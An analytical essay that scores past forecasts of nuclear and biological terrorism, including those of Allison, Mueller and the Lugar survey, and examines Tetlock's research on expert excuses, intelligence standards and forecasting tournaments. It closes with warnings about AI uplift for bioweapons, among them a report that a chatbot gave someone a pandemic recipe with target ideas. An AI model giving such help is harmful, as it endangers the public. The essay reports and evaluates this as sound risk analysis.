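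The record is also a much weaker test of moderate estimates. In a 2007 thesis Matthew Bunn, Allison's colleague at Harvard, used a mathematical model to estimate a 29% chance of nuclear terrorism over ten years. Two decades without an attack are only about twice as likely under Bunn's estimate as under Allison's, and about twice as likely under Albright's as under Bunn's. Scouras lists several other estimates whose forecast periods have also ended.

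| Who | Year | Chance of an attack within ten years | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Albright | 2005 | Under 1% | Under 0.0001 |
| Matthew Bunn | 2007 | 29% | 0.08 |
| William Perry, former defence secretary | 2004 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Graham Allison | 2004 | 51% | 0.26 |
| Richard Garwin, hydrogen bomb designer | 2007 | 65–89%, from 10–20% a year | 0.42–0.80 |

Garwin's estimate covered only American and European cities, so it was bolder than it looks. If the risk were 20% a year, the chance of the 19 years without a nuclear attack on those cities since he gave the estimate to Congress would be between 1% and 2%. At 10% a year, it would be about 14%, which is low but not absurd.

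Allison cited Garwin, Bunn and Perry in 2008 as support for taking the danger seriously. They do support that, but Bunn's estimate of a 29% chance of an attack contradicts Allison's claim that one was "more likely than not".

### Mueller's twenty barriers

Allison reached his estimate through a series of questions, which he set out in his Carnegie Council talk: who could carry out an attack, what weapon they could use, where they could get it, how soon, and how they could bring it into the United States. At each step he found a way terrorists could succeed. For example, he said they could ship a bomb as a tourist ships her golf clubs, with a less than 1% chance that anyone would inspect it. He ended by asking why an attack hadn't happened already, and concluded that Americans were "living on borrowed time".

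John Mueller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, considered much the same chain of steps and multiplied the odds of completing each one. In *Calming Our Nuclear Jitters*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, he counted twenty barriers between a terrorist group and a nuclear explosion. The group would have to bribe insiders who might betray it or sell it useless material, carry the uranium across borders with the police in pursuit, and recruit skilled machinists and scientists without making their families suspicious. It would then have to run a secret workshop for months, perhaps more than a year, and move a bomb weighing a ton or more to its target.

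Mueller gave the terrorists a 50% chance at each barrier, which he considered far too generous. The chance of clearing all twenty is then

0.5²⁰ ≈ 1 in 1,050,000

At one in three per barrier, which he thought somewhat more realistic, it falls to about 1 in 3.5 billion.

The calculation shows that a plot can be unlikely to succeed even when no single step is impossible, which Allison's reasoning overlooks. But it wrongly treats the barriers as independent, like twenty coin tosses. A group with the money, discipline and contacts to steal uranium is also better placed than most to smuggle it and keep a workshop secret.

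Suppose, for example, that one group in a hundred is exceptional and has a 90% chance of clearing each barrier, while the other 99 have slightly under 50%, so that the average is still 50%. The exceptional group would clear all twenty barriers about 12% of the time. A group picked at random would therefore have about a 1 in 800 chance of success, more than a thousand times Mueller's figure.

Mueller could reply that he meant the chance of clearing each barrier for a group that had already cleared the earlier ones. The multiplication would then be correct, but it would be odd to keep the chance at 50% for every barrier, since a group that has built a working bomb in secret is clearly capable. The number of barriers is also partly arbitrary. If he had merged them into ten, still at 50% each, the answer would have been about 1 in 1,000.

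Mueller's figure also applies to one attempt, while Allison's covers ten years, so comparing them requires an estimate of how many groups will try. Few seem to have tried so far. Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both showed an interest in nuclear weapons, but Mueller cites an al-Qaeda computer found in Afghanistan whose files showed a budget of only $2,000 to $4,000 for research on weapons of mass destruction, most of it for crude chemical work. With ten serious attempts in a decade at 1 in 800 each, the chance of an explosion is a little over 1%, close to Albright's estimate. Reaching Allison's 51% would take nearly 600 attempts. Correcting for dependence therefore shows that Mueller's "one in a million" is far too low, but his argument that the risk is small remains fairly strong.

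Mueller and Allison disagree more deeply about whether terrorists could build a bomb. Mueller quotes two Swiss government physicists who concluded that a group without a state behind it could hardly do so. Allison said that terrorists with 100 pounds of highly enriched uranium could build one in under a year, using the Hiroshima design, which was so simple that its makers never tested it before using it. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) is closer to Allison's view. Repeated government studies have found it plausible that a sophisticated group could make a crude bomb, and states have nearly always succeeded in their first nuclear test. In 1986 American intelligence agencies thought that a few terrorist groups were already able to build a bomb but unlikely to want to. If they were right, the low risk depends heavily on what terrorists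 want and how well governments guard their uranium, and either could change quickly.

In *A Response to the Nuclear Terrorism Skeptics*, Allison (2009) answered Mueller by pointing to the Cold War, when policymakers thought nuclear war unlikely but still did everything feasible to prevent it, because risk is likelihood multiplied by consequences. He used this formula again in 2018, when he admitted that he might have "slipped from analysis to advocacy" and wrote that whether the odds were 51% or 15% wasn't central.

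By his own formula, though, going from 51% to 15% removes more than two-thirds of the risk, and going to one in a million removes practically all of it. A cheap measure such as a better lock on a uranium store may be worthwhile at any of these figures, but an expensive one may not be. Mueller agreed that even a small chance of catastrophe can justify precautions, but thought that at some point the chance becomes small enough to live with. He noted that British submarines could kill millions of Americans at any time and hardly anyone worries about it.

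### The Lugar survey

Allison also took part in the largest survey of such estimates from the period. In late 2004 and early 2005 Richard Lugar, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, sent a questionnaire to 132 specialists in national security and the spread of weapons. Lugar had co-written the 1991 law under which the United States helped to secure and destroy Soviet weapons. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar 2005) reports the answers of the 85 who replied, including a former defence secretary, a former director of the CIA and General Norman Schwarzkopf, the coalition commander in the 1991 Gulf War. Lugar left out serving members of the administration and warned that the survey was not "a scientific poll".

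His questions were better than the commission's single sentence because they treated each weapon separately and, apart from the nuclear question, gave some idea of scale.

| Event within ten years | Average | Median | Outcome by early 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attack with a nuclear explosion, anywhere, by anyone | 29.2% | 20% | None |
| A major biological terrorist attack with "numerous fatalities" | 32.6% | 20% | None |
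| A major chemical terrorist attack with "numerous fatalities" | 30.5% | 15% | None, unless Iraq's chlorine bombs count |
| A dirty bomb affecting "a major portion of a city" | 39.8% | 40% | None |

The averages add up to 132%, so the group as a whole expected about 1.3 of the four kinds of attack within the decade. *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Booker, Baxter and Scouras, 2024), a Johns Hopkins University study of the survey, concluded that none had occurred since 2005. That conclusion is slightly hasty about chemical attacks, because Lugar hadn't specified that the chemical itself had to do the killing, so the chlorine bombs used in Iraq might count.

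One decade without an attack doesn't settle whether Lugar's forecast was wrong, just as it didn't for Allison's. Lugar put the combined chance of some attack at "as much as 70%", which leaves at least a 30% chance of none. He didn't explain the figure, and Booker and colleagues couldn't reproduce it from the averages or medians. It may come from treating the four ten-year medians as independent risks, which gives a 67% chance of at least one attack. The same calculation with the five-year medians gives 48%, close to the "as high as 50%" that Lugar reported for five years. But Lugar had also written, correctly, that the risks weren't independent and couldn't be combined this way.

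The experts' answers to the nuclear question ranged from 0% to 100%, with an odd cluster at 50–59% that may have come from people trying to say they had no idea. Scouras considered the lack of consensus the main finding, although most people who cited the survey quoted the average of 29%.

Later writers often misquoted Lugar's survey. Baxter, Booker and Scouras (2024) trace its later uses in an appendix, which includes a headline from Bellona, a Norwegian environmental group, announcing a 70% chance of a "nuclear terrorist act". The 70% was for all four types of weapon combined. A research paper from the same year applied the survey's 29% figure to an attack on the United States, though Lugar had asked about the whole world. Allison's forecast had changed in the opposite direction, from an attack on America to an attack anywhere in the world.

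Carl Bialik, a *Wall Street Journal* columnist, suspected that the survey answers were too high from the start. He argued that specialists in a danger gain prominence and funding when people think it is large, and that a politician who commissions a survey to raise awareness benefits from alarming results. The quiet decade can't settle whether he was right, because attacks of this kind are so rare.

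Lugar also asked how many more countries would acquire nuclear weapons, and the answers are a better test of Bialik's suspicion because new nuclear states are easier to count. Only North Korea has become one since the survey, testing its first bomb in 2006. The five-year forecasts fit this fairly well, as most respondents expected one or two new nuclear states. The longer forecasts were far too high. For ten years, 69 of 77 respondents predicted at least two, and the median was four. For twenty years, which ended in early 2025, 60 of 63 predicted at least two, and most said between four and ten. The errors on this question were nearly all overestimates, as Bialik expected, though this doesn't prove that the same people exaggerated terrorism.

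*Experts Predict 2010 Will Be Terrible* (2009), an Arms Control Wonk blog post by one of the 85 respondents, revisited "our pessimistic findings" months before the five-year forecasts expired. Few of the other respondents can be matched to their answers, because Lugar published all the participants' names but had promised not to say who gave which answer. Nobody outside his office could tell which four had put the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years at 100%.

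## How missed warnings were explained, and who answered for them

Lugar had promised his respondents anonymity, so nobody could ask most of them why their forecasts had failed. People who warned under their own names often said that governments had prevented the attack, perhaps because of the warning. In September 2002, Cheney gave this explanation for a year without terrorism. Clinton had given it in advance in January 1999.

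Prevention can be a good explanation for why a predicted attack did not happen. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, call forecasts that lead people to prevent the predicted event self-negating prophecies. If an agency had known enough in August 2001 to warn of the September attacks and stop the hijackers, its warning might have looked like a false alarm.

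In *A Response to Nuclear Terrorism Skeptics*, Allison (2009) cites President Kennedy, who saw a possibility that 15 to 25 countries would have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Allison credits Kennedy's alarm with starting the diplomacy that produced the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. By 2009 Allison counted eight and a half nuclear states, with North Korea as the half, and 40 countries that could have built a bomb but had renounced it. Many of those 40 may never have wanted one, but Sweden, South Korea and Taiwan all began work that could have led to a bomb and then stopped. Historians can therefore study programmes that the treaty and American pressure helped to end. If governments prevented a wave of terrorism with weapons of mass destruction, there should be similar evidence.

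### Prevention, luck or low risk

Perhaps the predicted attacks did not happen because the risk was high and governments reduced it, because the risk stayed high and the world was lucky, or because the risk was low throughout. A decade without an attack is consistent with all three explanations, but investigators should have found different evidence under each.

| Hypothesis | Advanced plots | Seized materials | Working programmes |
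|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Police and soldiers break up several | Large seizures at first, fewer as security improves | Some exist until governments destroy them |
| Luck | Several get far and fail by accident | Large amounts turn up by chance | Some run for years undisturbed |
| Low risk | Few or none | Small amounts, with no capable buyer | Groups fail early, even when nobody interferes |

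If guards lock up uranium before anyone tries to steal it, there is no foiled plot to show that prevention worked. The evidence has to come from how much material had been exposed and who wanted it.

Failed attempts are more informative than attacks because there should be more of them. Suppose that one serious attempt in five succeeds, where "serious" means that the group already has the material it needs and is working on the weapon. There should then be five times as many attempts as attacks, so a decade without any attempt is as informative as five decades without an attack. At Allison's odds of 51% per decade, the chance of a decade with no nuclear attempt at all is

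0.49⁵ ≈ 0.03

At Albright's 1%, the probability of a decade without a serious attempt is about 0.95. Such a decade therefore favours his estimate by more than 30 to 1, whereas the absence of an attack alone favours it by only 2 to 1.

The "one in five" figure is invented for illustration, and the calculation assumes that the public would hear about every attempt. If governments kept half of the failures secret, the ratio would fall to about 8 to 1. Officials have reasons for secrecy, such as protecting an informer, but they also like to announce foiled plots.

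### The biological programmes that failed

Nobody stopped Aum Shinrikyo's biological work. The cult had about $1 billion in the bank, and intelligence officials later testified that it had not been on "anybody's radar screen". But according to Leitenberg, it never obtained a strain that could cause disease between 1990 and 1993, and its attempts to grow and spread the strains it had also failed.

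Luck probably doesn't fully explain why the cult failed with biological weapons. It might have killed many people with a more dangerous strain, but it failed at several stages over several years and apparently couldn't work properly even with the strains it had. Because its sarin attacks did kill people, this failure is evidence of a low risk from biological weapons in particular, not from everything such a group might try.

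Al-Qaeda's programme, which began in Afghanistan in about 1997, ended by force when allied troops occupied its facilities in December 2001. If the group was close to having a weapon, the invasion prevented something terrible. But Leitenberg, who had studied declassified documents on the programme, thought it was nowhere near. He concluded that al-Qaeda had no disease-causing culture of anthrax and had barely got beyond early speculation, and he called its work "incompetent in the extreme".

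A presidential commission on intelligence disagreed in 2005, reporting that al-Qaeda had obtained a dangerous germ, which the commission called only "Agent X". Leitenberg took this to mean anthrax and believed the commission was mistaken. Outsiders can't settle the dispute, and it is the best reason to give prevention some of the credit. Even if the commission was right, having a germ is only an early step towards a weapon that could kill thousands.

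The following years fit the low-risk hypothesis better. By 2009 Leitenberg knew of no sign that al-Qaeda had resumed the work and no public sign that any other international terrorist group had started it. There was no evidence that a state had ever helped terrorists make biological weapons. He dismissed reports of al-Qaeda offshoots producing ricin in Britain, France and Iraq as spurious.

Police have since stopped at least one plot of this kind. In June 2018 German officers arrested a Tunisian supporter of Islamic State in Cologne who had made ricin in his flat, and a court later sentenced him to ten years in prison. But ricin isn't contagious, and the attack would have been far smaller than the ones Graham and Frist had in mind.

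No public evidence shows that a terrorist group was stopped when it was close to carrying out a mass-casualty biological attack. Allison notes that the budgets of American intelligence agencies doubled after 2001, mostly to find terrorists before they acted, so the search has not lacked money. Low risk is therefore the best explanation for the absence of biological attacks by organised groups. This explanation doesn't cover a trained insider like Bruce Ivins, who, if the FBI is right, already had the germs and the skill.

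### Uranium, warheads and al-Qaeda's leaders

Prevention is a more plausible explanation in the nuclear case because governments removed material that can be counted. In his 2018 article, Allison reported that the number of states with weapons-usable nuclear material fell from 52 in 1991 to 38 in 2009 and 24 in 2016. Owners had also closed more than 50 civilian research reactors or converted them to fuel that can't be used in a bomb. In 2010, Ukraine still had enough weapons-usable material for 15 bombs, some of it in Sevastopol, a city in Crimea. It had given up the last of this material by 2012, before Russia seized the city in 2014.

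Cheney had made an earlier nuclear prediction on *Meet the Press* in December 1991, when he was defence secretary and the Soviet Union was collapsing. He said that even if the Soviets kept control of 99% of their nuclear weapons, they could lose as many as 250. Congress then paid for a programme, led by Lugar and Senator Sam Nunn, that helped return weapons to Russia and eliminate others. Twenty-five years later, according to Allison, nobody had found a loose weapon. The programme may have worked extremely well, Soviet officers may have been guarding the warheads better than Cheney assumed, or both.

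In 2009 Allison cited an international database that listed 18 cases of uranium or plutonium trafficking over 12 years. No one had reported the material missing in any of these cases before police seized it. The luck hypothesis predicts this, because if owners don't notice thefts, the known cases are only the ones that police happened to catch.

But the amounts stolen were small. John Mueller counted ten known thefts of highly enriched uranium in ten years, totaling less than 16 pounds, under a sixth of what Allison thought terrorists would need for a simple bomb. The sellers also seem to have had trouble finding buyers. When police arrested Oleg Khinsagov, a Russian, in Georgia in 2006, he was carrying a 100-gram sample and looking for a buyer for the kilograms he claimed to have. Al-Qaeda would presumably have been interested, since bin Laden and his deputy had met two Pakistani nuclear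 scientists to discuss nuclear weapons. No public evidence shows that the group ever obtained the material.

So governments probably did reduce the nuclear risk, but from a level well below Allison's 51%. The evidence doesn't show how far below. A thief needs both unguarded uranium and a capable buyer. Governments worked mostly on the uranium, and capable buyers seem to have been rare from the start.

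Prevention can explain why the forecasts missed only if it came after they were made. The invasion of Afghanistan destroyed al-Qaeda's headquarters and training camps, but it came three years before Allison's first forecast and seven years before the commission's, so both forecasts should already have allowed for it. Later actions that could explain the misses include the killing of bin Laden in 2011 and the removal of material from 14 more countries between 2009 and 2016.

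The forecasters rarely used this defence. Graham and Talent said in January 2010 that the risk was still growing. Allison asked in the title of his 2018 article whether the world had beaten the odds or changed them. He listed the improvements but put the risk no lower than before, and evidently thought the world had mostly been lucky.

Yet Allison also described a puzzle that points to low risk. In the 16 years after September 2001, no terrorist attack of any kind had killed more than 100 people in the United States, although rifles, trucks and crowded places were easy to find. He suspected the reason was poor organisation, since very few terrorists could plan as well as the man behind the September 11 attacks. He warned that this could change overnight, and admitted doubts about whether analysts understood the problem.

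### Writing a condition that people can check

The forecasters could have avoided much of this argument by saying in advance which action would reduce the risk, and by how much. For example, the commission could have replaced "unless the world community acts decisively" with a pair of forecasts like the one below, which uses invented numbers.

| Countries with bomb material at the end of 2011 | Chance of a nuclear terrorist explosion in 2012 or 2013 |
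|---|---|
| 30 or fewer | 5% |
| More than 30 | 15% |

At the start of 2012, anyone could have counted the countries and discarded the row that didn't apply. The remaining row would have been an ordinary dated forecast with a Brier score. The difference between the rows would also have shown that the forecaster expected the action to reduce the risk by ten percentage points, which is useful to the people who have to pay for the action.

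The discarded row remains untested, because nobody can rerun those years with the uranium left where it was. Intermediate signs can help, since someone who believes the risk is high should expect to see events short of an explosion, such as the arrest of a group with several kilograms of uranium. Suppose she gives such an arrest an 80% chance by the end of 2011, and a sceptic gives it 10%. If there is no arrest, that outcome was 90% likely on the sceptic's view and 20% likely on hers, a likelihood ratio of 4.5 to 1 in the sceptic's favour.

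She has to name the sign beforehand. Otherwise she can treat an arrest as proof of the danger and the absence of arrests as proof that the plotters are well hidden. Gardner and Tetlock (2011) proposed a similar rule for policy debates in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*. Advocates on each side would specify what they expect their policy to achieve, what evidence would settle the matter, and when they would agree to say "I was wrong".

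### Tetlock's experts and their excuses

Philip Tetlock had good reason to want those conditions in writing. For almost 20 years he collected predictions from experts whose work involved political or economic forecasting, and then asked them about their mistakes. He published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

According to Collins in *Expert Political judgment*, Tetlock offered three possible outcomes for each question, such as a government losing, keeping or gaining strength at the next election, and the expert divided ten points among them. WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, a radio interview with Tetlock, gives the totals as 284 experts and more than 82,000 predictions. Gardner and Tetlock give 28,000 predictions. The larger number is about three times the smaller, probably because it counts each of the three outcomes separately.

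The average expert did only slightly better than random guessing, and slightly worse than simple formulas that assumed things would continue as they were. Tetlock found that the experts' style of thinking mattered more than their politics, qualifications or access to secrets. Those he called foxes, who combined many ideas and doubted themselves more, did somewhat better than those he called hedgehogs, who were very confident and explained most things with one big idea.

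Foxes also learned more from surprises. Tetlock had asked some experts beforehand how much a given outcome should change their minds. According to Collins, when events went against them, foxes changed their estimates by 59% of the amount they should have, and hedgehogs by only 19%. The hedgehogs made excuses instead, and most of those excuses also appear in the history of warnings about terrorism.

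| Excuse | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| "I was almost right" | Allison, defending his 2004 odds, mentioned dozens of failed attacks, such as the Detroit and Times Square bombs | Those bombs had nothing to do with nuclear weapons |
| "I was wrong only on timing" | Allison gave at least the same odds again, with a deadline of 2024 | That deadline has passed too |
| "I erred on the safe side" | Allison wrote that it didn't matter much whether the odds were 51% or 15% | This justifies precautions, not the figure of 51% |
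| "The conditions changed" | Clinton credited his own policies in advance for any absence of attacks | He could have said so however small the danger was |
| "The less likely thing happened" | Allison compared a decade to one toss of a coin | Each further decade makes this less convincing |

Allison appears so often because he is one of the few people who publicly discussed a missed forecast of this kind. Most others whose forecasts missed kept quiet, which left less to criticise.

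An excuse can also be true, since a forecaster can be right about a danger but a few years early. A fair test is whether forecasters would accept the same excuse from their opponents. Collins's *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* reports that the experts Tetlock studied often asked for credit for a near miss, but almost none suggested giving it to people on the other side. When Tetlock adjusted the scores to allow for near misses and for errors on the safe side, the hedgehogs still did worse.

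His own example of an error on the safe side concerned Iraq. He told WNYC Studios that an expert who had wrongly said a country had weapons of mass destruction could call this "the right mistake to have made", because underestimating the weapons would have been worse. An expert who argues this way confuses how likely the weapons are with whether to act. If missing a real danger is a hundred times as bad as a false alarm, acting makes sense once the probability reaches about 1%. An honest expert would then say "the chance is 1% and we should act", which sounds much less urgent than "more likely than not".

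### Why a false alarm costs less

Gomez (2025) observes in *What We Mean When We Call Something an Intelligence Failure* that most people hear "intelligence failure" and think of an event the agencies didn't predict. A missed attack has victims and a date, and Congress can hold an inquiry into who knew what. The cost of a false alarm is spread over many taxpayers and many years, and an undated warning has no day on which somebody would naturally ask about it.

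After an attack, people exaggerate how obvious it was beforehand, and they judge officials more by the outcome than by how carefully the officials reasoned. Both habits add to the imbalance, and Tetlock and Mellers list them among the reasons it is so hard to treat intelligence agencies fairly.

An official who understands this will warn even when she thinks an attack is very unlikely. Suppose she expects 100 units of blame for missing an attack and one unit for a false alarm. Warning then reduces the blame she can expect whenever she puts the chance of an attack above about 1%. Her warning can be honest, but listeners can learn from it only that she puts the chance above that level.

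Officials do sometimes get blamed for false alarms. American intelligence agencies were heavily criticized for saying that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, only a few years after they were criticized for missing the September 11 plot. Tetlock and Mellers call this alternation "accountability ping-pong". When critics punish a miss, the agencies lower their threshold for warnings, then raise it again after critics punish a false alarm. This changes the kind of mistakes they make, but doesn't make them any better at telling real dangers from imaginary ones. The agencies may also learn to hide their track records, since a clear record gives critics more to attack.

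People could be blamed for the Iraq estimate because it was a claim about what existed at the time. After the invasion, soldiers and inspectors could search the country, and they found no stockpiles. A warning about terrorism cannot be checked this way while the attack might still come.

Some critics have argued that the warnings of the 1990s did harm by drawing attention away from other kinds of attack. Bruce Hoffman, a terrorism specialist, told Congress after September 2001 that American planning for mass-casualty attacks had assumed germs or chemicals. Andrew Silke, an academic who surveyed research on terrorism, called the field's obsession with these weapons its second most serious failing before the attacks, after its neglect of al-Qaeda. William Stover, an Air Force major, set out to show in his master's thesis, *CBRN Terrorism Obsession Prior to 9/11* (2011), that this obsession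 had contributed to the disaster, but he found that it existed mainly in speeches. Research topics, policies and intelligence priorities had not followed the rhetoric closely enough to support his hypothesis.

### What the warnings helped to pay for

According to Leitenberg, the US government authorised $57 billion for biodefence between the anthrax letters and early 2009, and proposed about $10 billion more a year. The letters probably did more than any forecast to persuade Congress, but the warnings influenced how politicians interpreted them. Leitenberg reports that Cheney's office drove the Bush administration's emphasis on bioterrorism, and that one influence on Cheney was Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise in which former officials role-played the response to an imaginary smallpox attack.

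The money then gave people a reason to keep warning. Leitenberg listed a large federal bureaucracy, research institutes, journals and contractors, and Hoffman said that bioterrorism was "becoming a cash cow". Agreement among biodefence specialists is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among people with nothing to gain. This doesn't show that the warners were insincere or wrong, since someone who believes that an attack is coming will naturally look for a job preventing it.

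A Department of Homeland Security assessment in 2006 ranked 28 biological agents by multiplying the likelihood of an attack by its consequences. The likelihoods came largely from the judgement of dozens of experts, and Leitenberg suspected that hardly any real intelligence supported them. Gardner and Tetlock describe a similar kind of planning during the Second World War, when the young statistician Kenneth Arrow, later a Nobel laureate, warned his superiors that the army's month-long weather forecasts were worthless. They replied that the commanding general knew this but needed the forecasts "for planning purposes".

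Nobody seems to have lost a job because a forecast of terrorism with weapons of mass destruction didn't come true. Allison paid his bets and remained at Harvard. Graham and Talent later led a new organisation on the same subject. Tara O'Toole, who ran the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center's biosecurity centre, said in 2005 that "the age of Bioterror is now", and in 2009 she became head of science and technology at the Department of Homeland Security. Rumsfeld lost his post in 2006, but because of the war in Iraq.

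The news media had little reason to check experts' forecasts. Tetlock told WNYC Studios that confident hedgehogs provide better soundbites, and he told Knowledge at Wharton that an expert who wants attention shouldn't be diffident. In the WNYC interview, he said he wanted someone to monitor political commentators as people already monitor weather forecasters.

Dismissing forecasters for a single miss would be a mistake, however. Even good forecasters often miss, and if each miss ended a career, sensible people would go back to saying "not if but when". It would be enough to ask forecasters, on the day of the deadline, what they now think the annual risk is and why. Allison answered that question about three years late, and Graham and Talent apparently never answered it in public.

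The warners also have a serious defence of the spending. Preparing for an unlikely disaster can be right even if the forecast that prompted it was wrong, just as home insurance isn't wasted if the house never burns down. Whether this argument works for biodefence depends on the numbers. Suppose the country spends $10 billion a year, that this would halve the deaths in an attack, and that a life saved is worth $10 million, roughly the figure American regulators use.

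| Deaths without preparation | Lives saved | Value of lives saved | Annual probability at which spending breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5,000 | $50 billion | 20% |
| 100,000 | 50,000 | $500 billion | 2% |
| 1,000,000 | 500,000 | $5 trillion | 0.2% |

The calculation assumes a very effective programme and leaves out economic damage. Including that damage would make the spending easier to justify. But the calculation shows that the insurance argument still needs a probability. Allison wrote in 2009 that the difference between a 1% and a 20% likelihood was "relatively insignificant" to how the country should respond. If those are annual probabilities, the break-even point for an attack that would kill 100,000 people lies between them.

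Gardner and Tetlock make the same point about earthquakes. Tokyo builds its skyscrapers to the highest standard because a major earthquake will almost certainly hit the city, but a city with few earthquakes might reasonably spend its money on something else. They add that spending a few hundred million dollars to find dangerous asteroids may be sensible, but spending trillions on orbital defences probably isn't.

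A much smaller risk of attack can justify biodefence spending if the spending also helps against ordinary disease, as Henderson had argued in 1999. One biodefence project produced a safer smallpox vaccine, which doctors used in 2022 against an outbreak of mpox, a related disease. However, the government had let most of its earlier doses expire. Leitenberg complained that too much of the money had gone to work that didn't help against ordinary disease. He reported that the United States had spent about $1 billion since 2002 on vaccines and drugs against anthrax, which had killed five Americans in the attacks of 2001. Influenza killed an average of 36,000 a year, and he thought the country would have done better to build a plant for pandemic flu vaccine.

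### New rules for intelligence analysts

The biggest institutional change came from the errors over September 11 and Iraq, not from any missed forecast of terrorism with weapons of mass destruction. According to the National Intelligence University, those two failures led Congress in 2004 to require checks on whether intelligence reports expressed uncertainty properly. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies, turned this requirement into a directive, ICD 203, in 2007 and revised it in 2015 and 2023.

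ODNI's directive *Analytic Standards* (2015) sets a likelihood scale like Sherman Kent's and requires analysts to keep likelihood separate from confidence. An analyst can say that an attack is unlikely and, in another sentence, that she has low confidence in this judgement because her sources are poor. She should state the assumptions her conclusion depends on and name signs that would change her mind. She should also be clear about the "likelihood, timing, and nature" of an event so that others can assess the judgement's accuracy, and she should not avoid hard judgements for fear of being wrong.

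The Graham-Talent sentence would not have met the directive's standards. It has a deadline, but "more likely than not" isn't on the list of permitted terms, and it covers everything from "roughly even chance" to "almost certain". The nature of the event is unclear, and the sentence includes no signs that would change the estimate. But the directive binds only intelligence agencies, not commissions, senators or professors.

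Even the agencies may not follow the directive closely. A former analyst wrote in The Cipher Brief that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments they had written and edited used its framework, and that analysts usually just write "likely" or "unlikely", though this is one person's experience. A larger problem is that clearly worded judgements improve nothing unless someone later compares them with events. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, writes that American agencies have traditionally resisted collecting systematic data on their accuracy, on the grounds that it could expose analysts to excessive criticism.

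### Does keeping score improve forecasts?

In 2011 IARPA, a research agency within American intelligence, began a tournament in which five teams competed to forecast political and economic events. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited more than 2,000 volunteers, who made nearly a million forecasts. The best volunteers became known as superforecasters. Tetlock and Gardner claim in *Superforecasting* that the superforecasters outperformed professional analysts with access to classified information, though outsiders can't check the analysts' side of that comparison.

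The volunteers as a whole were moderately overconfident. When they gave an event a 95% chance, it happened about 85% of the time. Security officials did much worse. Friedman surveyed 1,894 of them, mostly military officers and civil servants from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. Between 2015 and 2023 they made 63,130 judgements about whether statements were true or would come true. Statements they considered 90% likely turned out to be true only 58% of the time. Almost all the officials (96%) would have scored better if they had been less certain about every answer.

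They were also especially prone to false positives, too often giving high probabilities to false statements. Friedman suggests this may help explain why governments exaggerate threats. But the surveys measured quick, individual intuition, and a commission that works for six months might do better. In a study Friedman cites of 1,514 forecasts about the Middle East, Canadian intelligence analysts were too cautious.

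In an experiment within Friedman's surveys, two minutes of training significantly reduced the officials' overconfidence. The Good Judgment Project reported that about an hour of training in probabilistic reasoning improved its volunteers' accuracy by roughly 10%.

The evidence that scoring itself improves forecasts is less direct, because tournaments score everyone who takes part and so have no unscored forecasters for comparison. Weather forecasters, who make explicit predictions and find out within days whether they were right, are among the best-calibrated professionals studied, but they also have good models and an easier subject. Scoring certainly shows which people and methods do better, and without it nobody could have identified the superforecasters or found out that two minutes of training improves forecasts.

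Forecasts about weapons of mass destruction take a long time to check. The most relevant evidence is Nicholas Miller's study of 199 judgements about the spread of nuclear weapons in American National Intelligence Estimates. According to Friedman's summary, the judgements were quite overconfident at first and became more accurate over time.

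## Warnings about AI and biological weapons: what they predict and by when

Since 2023, many of the most prominent warnings about biological weapons have been about artificial intelligence (AI), and some of the strongest come from the companies that build it. The warnings mostly concern large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Aum Shinrikyo had money and scientists but still failed to make a working biological weapon. A model that explained each step and helped correct mistakes might take a less capable group, or one person, much further.

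People in the field call this help uplift. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, in *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026), defined it as the "measurable increase in a person's ability to cause biological harm" with an AI system's assistance. Unlike Rumsfeld's and Graham's warnings, a warning about uplift can be tested before any attack. Researchers can give people a model and a laboratory task and see how they do.

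### What the warnings claim

The table gives an example of each main kind of claim. Two are from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude. He made one in testimony on 25 July 2023, at a hearing chaired by Senator Richard Blumenthal, and the other in a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. The testimony is printed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). The last example is from Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* (May 2025), which announced stricter safeguards that the company calls AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3.

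| Claim | Example | What would prove it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| An attack, with no date | Amodei, 2026, on malicious people who get an easy way to kill millions: "sooner or later one of them will do it" | Nothing |
| An attack by a date | Blumenthal, 2023: "2 years before we see some of the biological, most severe dangers" | Two years without such "dangers", whatever they are |
| A capability by a date | Amodei, 2023: a "substantial risk" that in "2 to 3 years" AI can "fill in all the missing pieces" | Tests of the models, if the odds were clearer |
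| Serious help not excluded | Anthropic, 2025, on its model Claude Opus 4: "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible" | Strong evidence that the model doesn't help |

"Not if but when" was common in the late 1990s but is hard to find in warnings about AI and biology. Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026) contains one of the nearest equivalents in that year's news, describing a growing risk that "one day a lethal human-made pathogen will emerge". This is a risk rather than a certainty, and it includes laboratory accidents as well as attacks. Amodei's "sooner or later" is closer to the slogan, but it applies only if malicious people get the means.

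Forecasts of an attack by a particular date are also rare, apart from some experts' numerical estimates. Blumenthal's remark comes close, but he spoke of seeing "dangers", which might mean an attack or only a model that could help with one.

Claims about what AI could do are far more common. In September 2026 a researcher at Google DeepMind told the *Financial Times* that information used to make a vaccine can also "create a bioweapon", according to Semafor's *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (2026). A Belfer Center paper describes a hypothetical plague or famine caused by "an individual with minimal training". According to Hersman and Nelson's *Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (2026), Rocco Casagrande, a former United Nations weapons inspector, brought White House officials a dozen test tubes in 2023 containing ingredients that could cause a pandemic if assembled properly.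 He said that a chatbot had given him the recipe, along with ideas about targets and weather.

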